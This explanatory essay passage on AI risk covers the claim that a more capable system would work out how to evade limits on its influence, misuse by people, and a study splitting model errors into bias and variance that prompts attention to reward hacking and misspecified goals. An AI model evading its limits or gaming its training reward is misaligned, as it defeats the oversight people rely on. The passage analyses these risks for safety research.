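Some dangers of AI don't depend on any of the criteria. Krueger argued that a system could threaten humanity's survival without being very rational, if it was a powerful enough replicator or optimiser. A program that copies itself from computer to computer could do enormous damage without planning anything. Shah asked how such a program could fail to be rational, unless Krueger meant something that replicates well but that nobody would call intelligent.

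Krueger discussed the thesis that AI systems become more rational as they become more capable, which he suspected was behind many disagreements about AI safety. If the thesis is true, people can't rely on limiting what a system can influence, because it will work out how to evade the limits. But he thought we should worry even if the thesis is false, because a system could be far more rational than people and still keep some biases that it never tries to correct.

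An extremely capable system can also be dangerous because of how people use it. A system that answers every question accurately and has no goals could still explain to a terrorist how to make a weapon. The essay *investigating the role of agency in ai x risk* treats agentic systems as one of several threats. Others include deliberate misuse, structural risks such as arms races, and accidents from complex interactions between systems. The essay describes four scenarios, which differ in whether transformative AI is agentic and whether it seeks power by default. Depending on the scenario, the essay suggests not building such AI, developing defences against agentic systems, or concentrating on the other threats.

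Evidence about how current models fail bears on which of these threats deserves more attention. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same task repeatedly and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The model's incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0 and it looks as if it were aiming at something other than 10. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same squared error, but its average answer is 10, so its incoherence is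 1 and it doesn't look as if it were aiming at something else.

The tests included multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

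This counts against expecting every failure of a capable system to serve some hidden goal. It is weaker evidence against the Misspecified Goal argument, because incoherence measures the share of the error due to variance, not its size. For example, a small model with a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4 has an incoherence of 40 per cent. A larger model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2 has an incoherence of 67 per cent, although it is both more accurate and more consistent. A model may also give erratic answers to hard exam questions and still be quite consistent about what it tries to achieve.

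Hägele and colleagues thought their results made it relatively more important to study reward hacking and misspecified goals, the mistakes people make when they tell a system what to aim for in training. Although an erratic system can do harm even with a good goal, giving a system the wrong goal introduces a bias that greater consistency will not remove.
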